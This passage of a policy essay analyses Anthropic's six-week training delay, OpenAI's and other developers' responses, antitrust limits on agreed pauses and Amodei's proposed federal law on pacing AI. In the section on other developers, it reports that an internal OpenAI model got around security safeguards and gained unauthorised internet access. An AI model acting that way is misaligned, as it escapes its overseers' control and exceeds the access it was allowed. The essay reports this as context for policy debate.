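But Amodei also acknowledges in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so second place might offer a better balance. Suppose leading the field improves rivals' practices enough to cut the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, but brings dangerous systems forward by six months, and each lost month of safety research adds half a point to that chance. The net benefit is 2 points. If a close follower cut the chance by 4 points and brought the systems forward by only two months, the net benefit would be 3 points. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so Anthropic's record of good practices isn't enough to settle the argument.

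A leader can reduce the harm by slowing down, provided it has a lead to give up. According to CA23, Anthropic probably won't have even a month's lead when it most needs time for safety research. If so, a delay as long as the current one would put it behind its rivals.

### How other developers responded

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. It paused for two weeks in August. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That month it also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests.

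Anthropic may not have copied OpenAI, although the dates alone suggest that it did. OpenAI's decisions in September each followed a specific failure, whereas Amodei said that Anthropic was acting before anything went wrong. He presented its measures as first steps towards the law he wants, not as requirements of Appendix A of Anthropic's safety policy. Both companies were also working with models that had become harder to control, which could explain their caution without any copying. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had already compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, although no formal agreement to slow down existed.

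A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

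Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the idea a week earlier, so the essay was probably not just a reaction to Amodei's. OpenAI said its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious companies need shared rules so they aren't left behind. OpenAI is not reported to have offered a new delay to match Anthropic's.

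Leaders of two other companies had supported Amodei's first essay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the "direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei.

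A developer gives up much less by endorsing an essay than by delaying a model. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, which is the kind of progress Amodei wants to slow. In early December it was unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer would delay anything in response. Anthropic's six-week delay had not ended, so rivals still had time to match it.

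### Why equal restraint is harder to demand

Unlike a company that wants the same permission as a rival, a company that calls for equal restraint is asking its rivals to give something up, so they have a strong reason to resist. The rivals may gain most by praising the idea and carrying on as before.

Anthropic also has a weaker fairness complaint than it had in June, when the government took Fable 5 off the market and left comparable models alone. This time Anthropic chose to delay its next model, so it can remove the inequality by ending the delay. Someone who wants all companies or none to hold back may be as satisfied with that as with a delay for everyone. The main argument for making rivals slow down therefore has to be danger to the public.

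Restraint is also harder to verify. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it has started a training run. Players in the laboratory race could see each other's moves, but rivals of an AI company that announces a pause have to take its word, and they may suspect that it is preparing the next model in private. Embedded evaluators could confirm a pause if they had access to all large training runs and were free to report what they saw. However, METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one selected run.

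Antitrust law creates another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, even because a rival has. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, they would be agreeing to keep new products from their customers.

Good intentions may not make such an agreement lawful. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. The argument that competition makes AI companies careless seems uncomfortably similar.

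Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, which can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution-control equipment. The case ended in a settlement.

Even a public offer can lead to antitrust charges. On a 2004 earnings call, Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, proposed terms for ending a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A cautious lawyer would still object to a chief executive saying "we will pause if you do", even though the offer would be about safety and not prices.

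These cases allow some cooperation. Courts judge most joint standards by their overall effect on competition, and a common test for dangerous capabilities is easier to defend than an agreed halt. The Supreme Court also held in 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, that antitrust law generally does not forbid companies from campaigning together for legislation. Amodei and Altman can therefore ask Congress for a slowdown that would be risky to arrange between themselves.

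### A law that would bind everyone

Amodei's proposed law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The law would address each of the obstacles to equal restraint. Companies could wait without making an agreement with their competitors, because the law would require it. Evaluators could check that everyone was waiting, and a careful company would lose less ground if its rivals had to wait too.

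He suggests two ways to control the pace. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or stop them from training and deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. A limit on computing power would hold back a well-prepared company as much as a careless one. A new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary.

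Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with the federal rules to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, though critical of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with both points. These positions make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to get weak federal rules in place of stronger ones.

Other critics distrust the source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is leading the race whose pace he wants to set. A rule that slowed everyone equally could preserve Anthropic's lead. A waiting period for every large new model would tend to keep the companies in their current order, but one that applied only to models more capable than any before them would hold back the leader while followers caught up.

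Amodei published his proposal less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI and the technology industry's political influence. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had said in September that a Democratic majority would make regulating AI a priority, and his party then won the House.

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports there. He argues that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments respond to accidents, but it wouldn't show either government whether the other's companies had stopped training. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that a pause Anthropic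 had proposed earlier would depend on effective verification and on both countries taking part under the same conditions.
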